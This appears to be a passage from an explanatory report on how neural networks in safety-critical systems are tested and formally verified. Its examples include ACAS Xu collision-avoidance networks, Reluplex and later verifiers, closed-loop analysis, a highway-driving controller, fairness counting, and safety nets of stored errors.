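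Even a rare error matters in a large fleet. Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in four cities in the first half of 2026. At that pace, an error that occurs once every 10 million miles would happen about every three weeks.

Defenders of these tests reply that an ordinary test set can miss serious faults. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen images were enough to run every line of code in their driving networks, but strongly activated less than 4 per cent of the neurons. Software tests are usually judged by how much of the code they run, so these would have looked complete. The example shows that this standard reveals little about a network, although activating more neurons would not prove a network safe either.

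Jev is an even clearer example. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it a well-known puzzle about whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second cannot be more likely, because everyone it describes also fits the first. Jev was right all 500 times. On an adapted version of the puzzle, Jev was wrong all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 puzzles of this kind, it broke the rule in 54 per cent of 15,000 answers. Testing it only on the well-known version would have suggested that it reliably followed the rule.

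The reply is therefore a convincing reason to run such tests, but not to use them to estimate how often failures happen. A network that passes may still have harmful inputs. Ruling them out takes a mathematical proof, which Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) described as still limited to small systems in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*.

In sentencing, the conditions that provoke a bias are common. Every defendant has a sex, a background and a way of speaking, so a model that responds to these in a test would also do so in ordinary cases. A better objection to these experiments is that the models decided alone, whereas a judge could reject a model's recommendation. But the judge would first have to notice the bias, which is difficult from a single case and an explanation that does not mention it.

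## Simulation tests of aircraft collision avoidance and its neural-network versions

Controlled tests can show that a system fails, but not how often it will fail in use. Engineers can estimate that rate for aircraft collision avoidance because they have radar records of how real aircraft fly near one another and can simulate millions of similar encounters. Waiting for accidents would take far too long, since jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's traffic, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

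### From written rules to a table of costs

Airliners currently carry TCAS II, whose designers wrote its rules by hand. The system projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and works out how close they will pass and how soon. If they will pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. The pilot then gets a resolution advisory, which is the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. A traffic advisory, which usually comes earlier, only warns the pilot that another aircraft is near.

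TCAS II has a good record, but its rules are hard to change because, as Katz and colleagues explain, engineers cannot easily predict how a small edit will affect the collision risk and the number of false alarms. The rules also work poorly when people do something unexpected. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory.

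The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a calculation that treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving) and the advisories available in each. For every state and advisory, it gives the probability of each possible next state, allowing for an intruder that speeds up or turns at random and a pilot who responds late. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and, to discourage needless alarms, a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

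A method called dynamic programming then finds the best advisory for every state by working backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. In this invented example, a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10 for each step it lasts. If the aircraft are at the same height one step before meeting, the chance of a collision without an advisory is 40 per cent, so the expected penalty is 400. An advisory to climb cuts the chance to 5 per cent and the expected penalty to 50 + 10 = 60. Climbing is therefore the best choice, and the state is assigned a penalty of 60. If the aircraft are well apart in height, the chance of a collision without an advisory is 0.1 per cent, so the best choice is to give no advisory, with an expected penalty of 1.

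The computer now moves back one step. Suppose the chance of ending up at the same height is 30 per cent without an advisory and 2 per cent with a climb. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 1 = 18.7, while climbing has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 1 = 12.2, so the pilot should climb. If the chance without an advisory were only 10 per cent, the expected penalty for doing nothing would be 6.9 and waiting would be better, because the pilot could still climb on the next step.

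The computer repeats this for every state and stores the expected cost of each advisory in a table, so the aircraft's own computer only has to look it up. Because sensors are imperfect, the system averages the stored costs over several states the aircraft might be in, giving more weight to the more likely ones, and issues the advisory with the lowest average. Designers can also add costs at this stage, for example to discourage descents near the ground.

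The absence of an advisory does not always mean that the aircraft are safe. When a collision is so close that no manoeuvre would help, an advisory only adds to the penalty, so the lowest-penalty choice is to issue none.

### The variants and the size of the Xu tables

ACAS Xa, for airliners and other large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, is still under development. ACAS Xu, for drones, can issue turn advisories as well as vertical ones. None is in wide use. According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, Xa is approved for European airspace but not yet deployed, and the manufacturer ACSS plans to certify Xu equipment in 2027 and Xr around 2029.

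The horizontal part of Xu, which researchers have tried to replace with neural networks, chooses among its five advisories on the basis of seven variables. Boniol and colleagues give the number of grid values for each:

| Variable | Meaning | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 41 |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | 39 |
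| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | 39 |
| v_own | Speed of the drone | 12 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | 5 (a separate table for each) |

Each table covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, so the five tables cover about 449 million. Each takes up 944 megabytes, for a total of 4.7 gigabytes. The tables account for the previous advisory so that the system does not keep switching the direction it advises turning.

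The designers made the tables far smaller by describing the vertical situation with a single number, τ. Adding another variable with 40 grid values would make each table 40 times as big.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Engineers test the logic on simulated encounters that resemble real ones. They search radar recordings for aircraft that came near each other, then fit one statistical model to how the encounters began and another to how the aircraft moved from moment to moment. Together these form an encounter model, which can generate any number of new encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a widely accepted set of encounters based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. In this set, the two aircraft's movements are related because controllers often direct both.

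Engineers then run each encounter with and without the system and count near mid-air collisions. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) ÷ P(near mid-air collision without it)

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every near mid-air collision. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) applies the same measure to pilots who avoid each other by sight, and splits it into unresolved and induced risk. Suppose a set of encounters produces 1,000 near mid-air collisions without the system. With the system, 100 of them still happen, and 20 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The unresolved risk ratio is 0.10,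 the induced risk ratio is 0.02 and the total is 0.12. Some induced cases are unavoidable, but a large number would suggest the logic is creating danger.

In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft had it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both had it and both crews obeyed it. The Flight Safety Foundation reported simulations in which an early prototype of ACAS X was 10 to 20 times better than TCAS II at avoiding near mid-air collisions in some kinds of encounters.

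Dangerous encounters are rare even in simulation. If one encounter in a billion ended in a near mid-air collision, engineers would have to simulate billions to measure the rate. They therefore generate dangerous encounters more often than they naturally occur, then give each a smaller weight in the final average. The results still depend on how well the encounter model matches the real airspace, which is a problem for new kinds of drone because there may be little data on how they fly.

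Flight tests provide a check on the simulations. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months. This was far too little flying to measure a collision rate, but it exposed problems with the alerts and helped engineers correct their simulations.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. According to Wagner's presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb or descend. TCAS II withholds all resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft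 is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Its designers chose these altitudes to limit false alarms near airports.

The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on the jet, and the traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier. That would have given the crew more time to look for the helicopter, but airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. ACAS Xa has the same inhibit altitudes as TCAS II, so it would not have issued a resolution advisory either.

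In one simulation, investigators lowered the inhibit altitude to 300 feet, and the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. In another, they left the jet's TCAS II unchanged and put a development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, which cut the risk by more than 50 per cent. These percentages apply only to encounters like this one. They presumably come from many variations on the accident, since a single replay either ends in a near mid-air collision or does not.

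All of these simulations used the standard logic, not a neural network. They also show that much can depend on a setting outside the table. Even with a perfect table, the system would not have told the jet's crew to climb, because it was not allowed to give that advice so close to the ground.

*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) gives a warning time of 59 seconds for a collision avoidance system that uses ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The traffic advisory in the ACAS Xa simulation came only about 28 seconds before the collision, so the 59 seconds probably refers to a different kind of alert. In November 2026, congressional negotiators agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*), but Congress had not yet passed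 the bill.

Lowering the inhibit altitudes could bring back the false alarms they prevent. The NTSB has therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study whether the change is feasible before requiring it. RTCA's *Minutes SC147 WG75 Meeting108* (2025) record that the committee responsible for the standard planned a report on lower inhibit altitudes that would keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

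Pilots seem to favour the change. In NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, all 12 pilots wanted different limits from those of TCAS II, although several felt they knew too little to recommend an altitude. But NASA chose scenarios in which it considered an alert justified, so the pilots' answers are weak evidence about how they would react to extra false alarms on ordinary approaches.

### Compressing the Xu table into 45 networks

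Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to reproduce the Xu table. It saved memory but took 50 times as long as looking up the answer, a serious problem for older avionics, which have one second to choose an advisory and may have to consider up to 30 intruders. The researchers therefore split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine τ values and five previous advisories, and trained a small network on each. The system runs only the network that fits the current situation, which made it slightly faster than the table.

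The 45 networks that most researchers now study have six layers of 50 neurons, with the five remaining variables as inputs. The weights and biases in each network add up as follows:

- inputs to first layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300
- five connections between layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750
- last layer to outputs: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255
- total: 13,305

The 45 networks have 598,725 parameters in total. At four bytes each, the parameters take up about 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of Julian and colleagues' table. The five tables that Boniol and colleagues used are about 2,000 times as large as the networks.

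The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so a network must preserve the order of the table's scores as well as approximate their values. Suppose the table gives a weak left 10.0 and a strong left 10.3. A network that gives them 10.2 and 10.1 is off by only 0.2 on each, but it picks the wrong advisory. When Julian and colleagues trained their large network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it chose the same turn as the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases. They then changed the loss function to penalise errors that could change the order more heavily, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

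### How well the networks match the tables

Boniol and colleagues compared one network for each previous advisory with the matching table. Agreement varied from network to network:

| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

A single average would hide most of this. If 90 per cent of states were clear of conflict, a network that matched 98 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the turns would have an overall accuracy of 94 per cent, while a useless system that never issued a turn would score 90 per cent.

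The three networks that matched the table most often on "clear of conflict" matched it least often on turns. Issuing fewer turns than the table would produce this pattern, but Boniol and colleagues do not break the errors down by type, so their results don't show how many were missed turns and how many were milder mismatches.

#### The networks probably learned from a different table

A comparison like this measures the loss from compression only if the networks learned from the tables they are compared with, and they almost certainly did not. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed has 120 million states, including all previous advisories, while the five tables in the 2026 comparison have 449 million. The newer tables also have ten values of τ, but the networks cover nine.

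The dates support the same conclusion. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method of proving properties of neural networks, already describes 45 networks with 300 neurons each, the same design that Boniol and colleagues tested. Boniol and colleagues cite the official ACAS Xu standard of December 2020 for the layout of their tables. Networks from 2017 could not have learned from a table published three years later. The title of a later analysis, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), also describes what the networks compress as an early prototype.

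The low agreement on turns therefore reflects both the networks' errors in copying the old table and the designers' changes between that table and the new one. Nobody can separate the two using the published percentages. The 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues reported did come from a comparison with the right table, but it was for their single large network, not the 45 small ones.

This makes the 2026 figures weaker evidence that neural networks compress tables badly, but they are still good evidence that these particular networks should not replace the current tables. A fairer test would be to train new networks on the current tables and report their agreement on turns separately. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested networks on the same tables, and their better designs matched at least 97 per cent of the data. But they used simplified versions of the system, and that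 figure again averages over all states.

### Why disagreement is not a collision rate

The 60 per cent agreement on turns does not show how often a drone would collide in dangerous encounters. The percentages give every grid point the same weight, including combinations of speed and position that aircraft rarely reach. The system also chooses a new advisory every second, so a later one can correct a mistake. Some disagreements hardly matter, because the two advisories are almost equally good. Real aircraft are also nearly always between grid points, and the comparison covered only the grid points themselves.

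Simulated encounters give a more direct answer. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million of them with an updated table and with successive sets of 45 networks:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First set of networks | 1,846 | 57% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the costs | 1,564 | 61% | 4.4% |
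| Final set | 1,451 | 65% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25 per cent more near mid-air collisions than the table and issued fewer alerts. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to a penalty that made the table's values jump from one state to the next, a pattern that is hard to reproduce with a small network. They removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back afterwards. They also trained the final set to allow for the extra penalties that designers have the system add in flight.

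The final set of networks had 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reversed its advice about 16 per cent more often, which could make pilots trust it less. Overall, networks trained and tested with care performed about as well as the table they copied. This result applies to networks with 45 neurons in each layer, not to the ones Boniol and colleagues tested.

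In an earlier run of 1.5 million encounters, the large network differed from the table at about 2 per cent of grid points but had 18 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions (roughly 190 against 230). Julian and colleagues think this is because the network's scores change smoothly between grid points, while their version of the table used the score at the nearest point. With so few collisions, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

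These simulations measure average risk and can easily miss a rare fault. If a network failed badly in one encounter out of 100 million, a run of 10 million encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such failure. *Reluplex* similarly notes that the 1.5 million simulated encounters engineers used in earlier testing cannot prove that no input produces a wrong advisory.

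## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

A mathematical proof can rule out the rare faults that simulation misses, because it covers every input in a range, including the values between test points. Engineers first have to turn a safety requirement into a property, which is a precise statement about a network's inputs and outputs.

### From a requirement to a property

One requirement for ACAS Xu is that it should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Reluplex*, a team at Stanford University expressed this as limits on a network's five inputs:

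- distance to the intruder: 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder: within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- heading of the intruder relative to the drone: at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 is exactly opposite
- speed of the drone: at least 980 feet per second
- speed of the intruder: at least 960 feet per second

The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the property holds if "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score for inputs within these limits.

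A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for a counterexample, which is an input within the limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

### How Reluplex searches

Apart from its ReLUs, a network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Computers can efficiently solve problems that involve only these operations with the simplex method, which starts from trial values, finds one that is outside its limits and adjusts it. It repeats this until all the values are within their limits or it can show that no set of values can be.

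ReLUs complicate this because each one is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and simplex can handle it. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

Reluplex puts off choosing between the cases for as long as it can:

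1. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may disagree at first.
2. It uses simplex to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. It picks a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two. This may break another constraint, so it returns to step 2.
4. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case, and solves each separately.

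As it searches, Reluplex tightens the limits on each variable. If it finds that a ReLU's input must be positive, for example, only the active case remains. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends either with a counterexample or with a contradiction in every branch, which proves that no counterexample exists.

### A network with two ReLUs

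This invented network has one input, x, between −1 and 2, and two neurons whose outputs it adds together:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a + b

Suppose the property is that y always stays below 1.5. Reluplex looks for an input that makes y at least 1.5. It might start with x = 0, a = 1.5 and b = 0, which gives y = 1.5. But neuron a then has an input of 0 and an output of 1.5, which is impossible for a ReLU. Reluplex repairs this by raising the neuron's input to 1.5, so x = 1.5. The input to neuron b is then −0.5, so b = 0 is also correct. All the constraints now hold, so x = 1.5 is a counterexample.

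Now suppose the property is that y always stays below 3. Neither neuron's output can be more than 2, so for y to reach 3, both must be at least 1. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so a = x and b = 1 − x. These add up to 1, which contradicts y being at least 3 and so proves the property.

Reluplex did not have to split either problem. A solver that tried every combination would have worked through four cases:

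| Neuron a | Neuron b | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | 1 − x, so at most 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | None |

### Results on ten ACAS Xu properties

The Stanford team tested ten properties on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. Some properties applied to only one network.

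| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
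| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

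Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. Property 6 took 50 hours to prove for a single network. Property 7 covers almost every distance, angle and speed, which helps explain why Reluplex could not finish it.

Nearly all the counterexamples concerned property 2, and the team judged the networks' behaviour there acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the team said that retraining would address it.

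The team also tested for erratic behaviour by checking whether a small change to the inputs could change the advisory. They chose five sets of input values for one network. For three, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input value would alter the advisory. For the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it but a change of 0.025 could not. These proofs do not cover inputs further away from those five.

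A network's design affects how hard it is to verify. Kuper and colleagues observed that networks with many narrow layers are generally easier to verify than those with a few wide ones. Dividing the ACAS Xu controller into 45 networks also made the proofs easier.

### Faster verifiers and larger networks

The leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which calculates the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. In the two-ReLU network, x lies between −1 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds on y are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 3.

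Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the problem into parts. If x is at most 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 2, so y is at most 2.5. If x is at least 0.5, the two limits swap and y is again at most 2.5. In both parts y is below 3, so the proof is complete.

Sloping lines can give tighter bounds than fixed numbers. Over this range, a is never more than ⅔(x + 1), and b is never more than ⅔(2 − x). Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, without any splitting. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many parts of a problem at once.

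*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged less than two and a half minutes per problem. Participants propose the problems and vote on which to include, so the result does not show how often the verifier would succeed on what an aircraft or car manufacturer might want to prove.

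The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, one for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Since verifiers can have bugs, the organisers eventually want them to produce proofs that other software can check.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But for each problem involving that classifier, a verifier only has to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one particular image can change its label, and some problems allow only a single pixel to change. Other designs are difficult to verify even at a much smaller size. The competition's vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images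 correctly. Their designers had shrunk them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

### Single advisories and whole encounters

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single output at one moment, but whether a drone avoids a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Closed-loop analysis studies the network and the aircraft together over time.

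Bak and Tran did this for the same early networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory immediately and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near mid-air collision, divided into about 1.27 million groups, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier positions from which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid so that they had to run it on only a finite number of cases.

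If a path led back to a point outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, the researchers replayed it without the rounding. They usually found a real failure within a minute. In one, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone still could not get out of the way. In another, more worrying failure, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

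Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. With the aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 failures on average. Even 150 million encounters included no failure with a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. However, they checked the separation only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method that covers every instant, but its ACAS Xu example fixes the initial speed of each aircraft.

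The failures show that good behaviour on individual properties does not guarantee a safe flight. It is unclear whether compression caused them, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks and not the table, which might have made some of the same mistakes.

### Rounding errors

Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 100 million. Subtracting before adding gives 1. A network performs thousands of additions, and its output can depend slightly on their order.

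Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's conclusions. They developed an efficient way to find inputs for which a network breaks a robustness property that a verifier claims to have proved. They also designed networks to make another verifier give wrong answers.

Reluplex has the same weakness. It checks its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrects the error if it is too large, but the Stanford team acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The verification competition used to allow a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove a property while another produced a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers stopped letting such borderline counterexamples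 overrule a proof.

Rounding error is probably the easiest of the gaps to close. A verifier can include the worst possible rounding error in its bounds, though this makes it slower. An advisory that changes because of rounding must have been almost tied with another, so the change will often matter little. An attacker who can choose the inputs is a bigger concern, because they can search for the cases where it does matter.

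### What a property leaves out

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. Property 3 covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' input range. At the speeds in the property, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, that is not enough to prevent a near mid-air collision.

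Property 5 covers an even later stage, when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away at the same height, which already counts as a near mid-air collision. A network could satisfy both properties and still give bad advice throughout the approach.

A better set of properties would specify when the drone should start turning, but this depends on the speeds and headings of both aircraft and on what the intruder might do next. Clavière and colleagues argue that engineers usually cannot write a complete and correct specification for a network. Instead, they have a set of examples, which specifies the right answer only for those inputs. ACAS Xu is an exception because it has a lookup table to check against.

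### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead" can be written as a range of numbers. A camera image is a list of brightness values, and a pedestrian can appear anywhere in it, at any size, in any clothing and partly hidden behind a car. Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula could detect pedestrians itself, so there would be little need for a neural network to do it.

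Researchers have two ways around this. The simpler one is to take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. The competition's traffic-sign problems use three photographs per network. But shifting a sign slightly to one side can change many pixels by more than the proof covers, even though a person would barely notice the shift.

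Another approach is to use a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, this generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly. One proof can cover a range of scenes, but only those the generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

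### A highway-driving network

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) avoided the problem of images by giving a network the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The network drove a car along one lane of a simulated highway and could brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

They also found a way to prove properties of whole journeys by checking individual decisions. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that a car that follows a certain rule will never hit the car ahead, however long the trip. Then they used a verifier to check whether the network always followed the rule.

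The rule compares where the two cars would stop. To keep its speed until its next decision, the car must have:

gap > v²/(2b) + vT + L − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed and b is the braking it can rely on, while u is the speed of the car ahead and B is its hardest possible braking. T is the longest time between decisions, and L is the length of a car. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind one doing 20. If both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, T is one second and L is 5 metres, the gap must be more than 90 + 30 + 5 − 40 = 85 metres.

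The network broke the rule in 14,917 regions of its input range. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes when the car in front behaved as it usually does in the simulator, and braking could have prevented all of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

Prebet and colleagues attribute this partly to training, in which the cars ahead rarely braked hard. The network's own brakes also always worked at full power in training, and there were probably too few starting positions. In a separate test with an emergency stop ahead and weaker brakes, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trials. Adding a monitor that overrode any decision that broke the rule reduced the crashes to zero.

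They then trained a smaller network on drives with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test drives without a crash. Those drives alone show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the crash rate in such conditions was below about 0.3 per cent. The verifier still found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rule. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes when the car in front drove as usual and 8,713 with emergency stops. These totals are not crash rates, because the simulations deliberately started from dangerous situations. The second check covered up to five cars instead of two, so the totals also do not show that retraining made the network worse.

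In the simulator's default settings, "brake" meant lowering a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would speed up if "braking" lowered its target from 20 to 15. Prebet and colleagues noticed that this did not match the written specification and trained their networks with actions that did. Otherwise, their proof would have described a car that behaved differently from the one in the simulator.

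### Counting unfair predictions

In sentencing, the property to verify is usually fairness. One definition is that changing only a person's sex or race should not change the prediction. An ordinary verifier can find a pair of inputs that breaks this property, but a single pair does not show whether the problem is rare or widespread. Baluta and colleagues therefore developed a method for estimating how many such pairs exist.

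Their program, NPAQ, translates the network and the property into one large logical formula. Each solution is an input for which changing the sensitive attribute has the specified effect, such as lowering a predicted income. There may be too many solutions to list, so NPAQ divides them at random into groups of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one group and multiplies by the number of groups. Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and the program divides the solutions into about a million groups (2²⁰). If one group contains 50 solutions, there are about 52 million in total, or 5 per cent of all possible inputs. The user chooses the acceptable error and how confident to be that the estimate falls within it.

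Baluta and colleagues used their tool, NPAQ, to test how marital status, sex and race affected the income predictions of networks trained on US census data. NPAQ works only on simplified networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Across all their experiments, it solved 97 per cent of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with up to about 51,000 parameters.

The counts give every possible input the same weight, so they do not measure harm to real people. If age and education are inputs, a 17-year-old with a doctorate counts as much as a 40-year-old with a high-school diploma. Suppose changing a person's sex changes the prediction for 20 per cent of possible inputs. If real people make up only 1 per cent of all possible inputs, the prediction might change for all of them or for none. Baluta and colleagues suggested weighting the inputs by how common they are, but left this for future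 work.

A test that changes only one attribute also misses indirect discrimination. A risk score that does not use race as an input would pass, because changing race could not change the score. Its false positive rates could still differ by race as widely as those ProPublica found in Broward County.

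## Safeguards that catch a network's errors

Engineers who cannot prove that a network will always behave well can add a more trustworthy safeguard to catch its errors, such as a stored list of the network's mistakes, a separate braking system or a person. The safeguard can prevent harm only if it detects an error while there is still time to act. This is easiest in aircraft collision avoidance, because a table of the intended answers already exists.

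### A stored list of mistakes

In aircraft collision avoidance, a safety net is a list of every grid point where a network's advisory differs from the lookup table's, along with the table's advisory at that point. Engineers build the list after training the network by running it on every grid point and comparing its advisory with the table's.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Suppose a drone with HCAS meets an intruder 8,600 feet away, at an angle of 30 degrees and a relative heading of 170 degrees, 12 seconds from its closest approach. The previous advisory was "weak right". The system would handle the query like this:

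1. It rounds the measurements to the nearest grid point: 9,000 feet, 27 degrees, 171 degrees and 10 seconds.
2. It selects the network and the list for 10 seconds and "weak right", one of 40 such pairs.
3. It looks for the grid point in the list. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory and does not run the network.
4. If the point is not there, it runs the network, whose advisory at that point the engineers have already checked.

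The engineers identified the network's errors beforehand, so nothing has to judge during the flight whether the network is wrong. Even a poor network becomes safe in this sense, though its list of errors will be longer.

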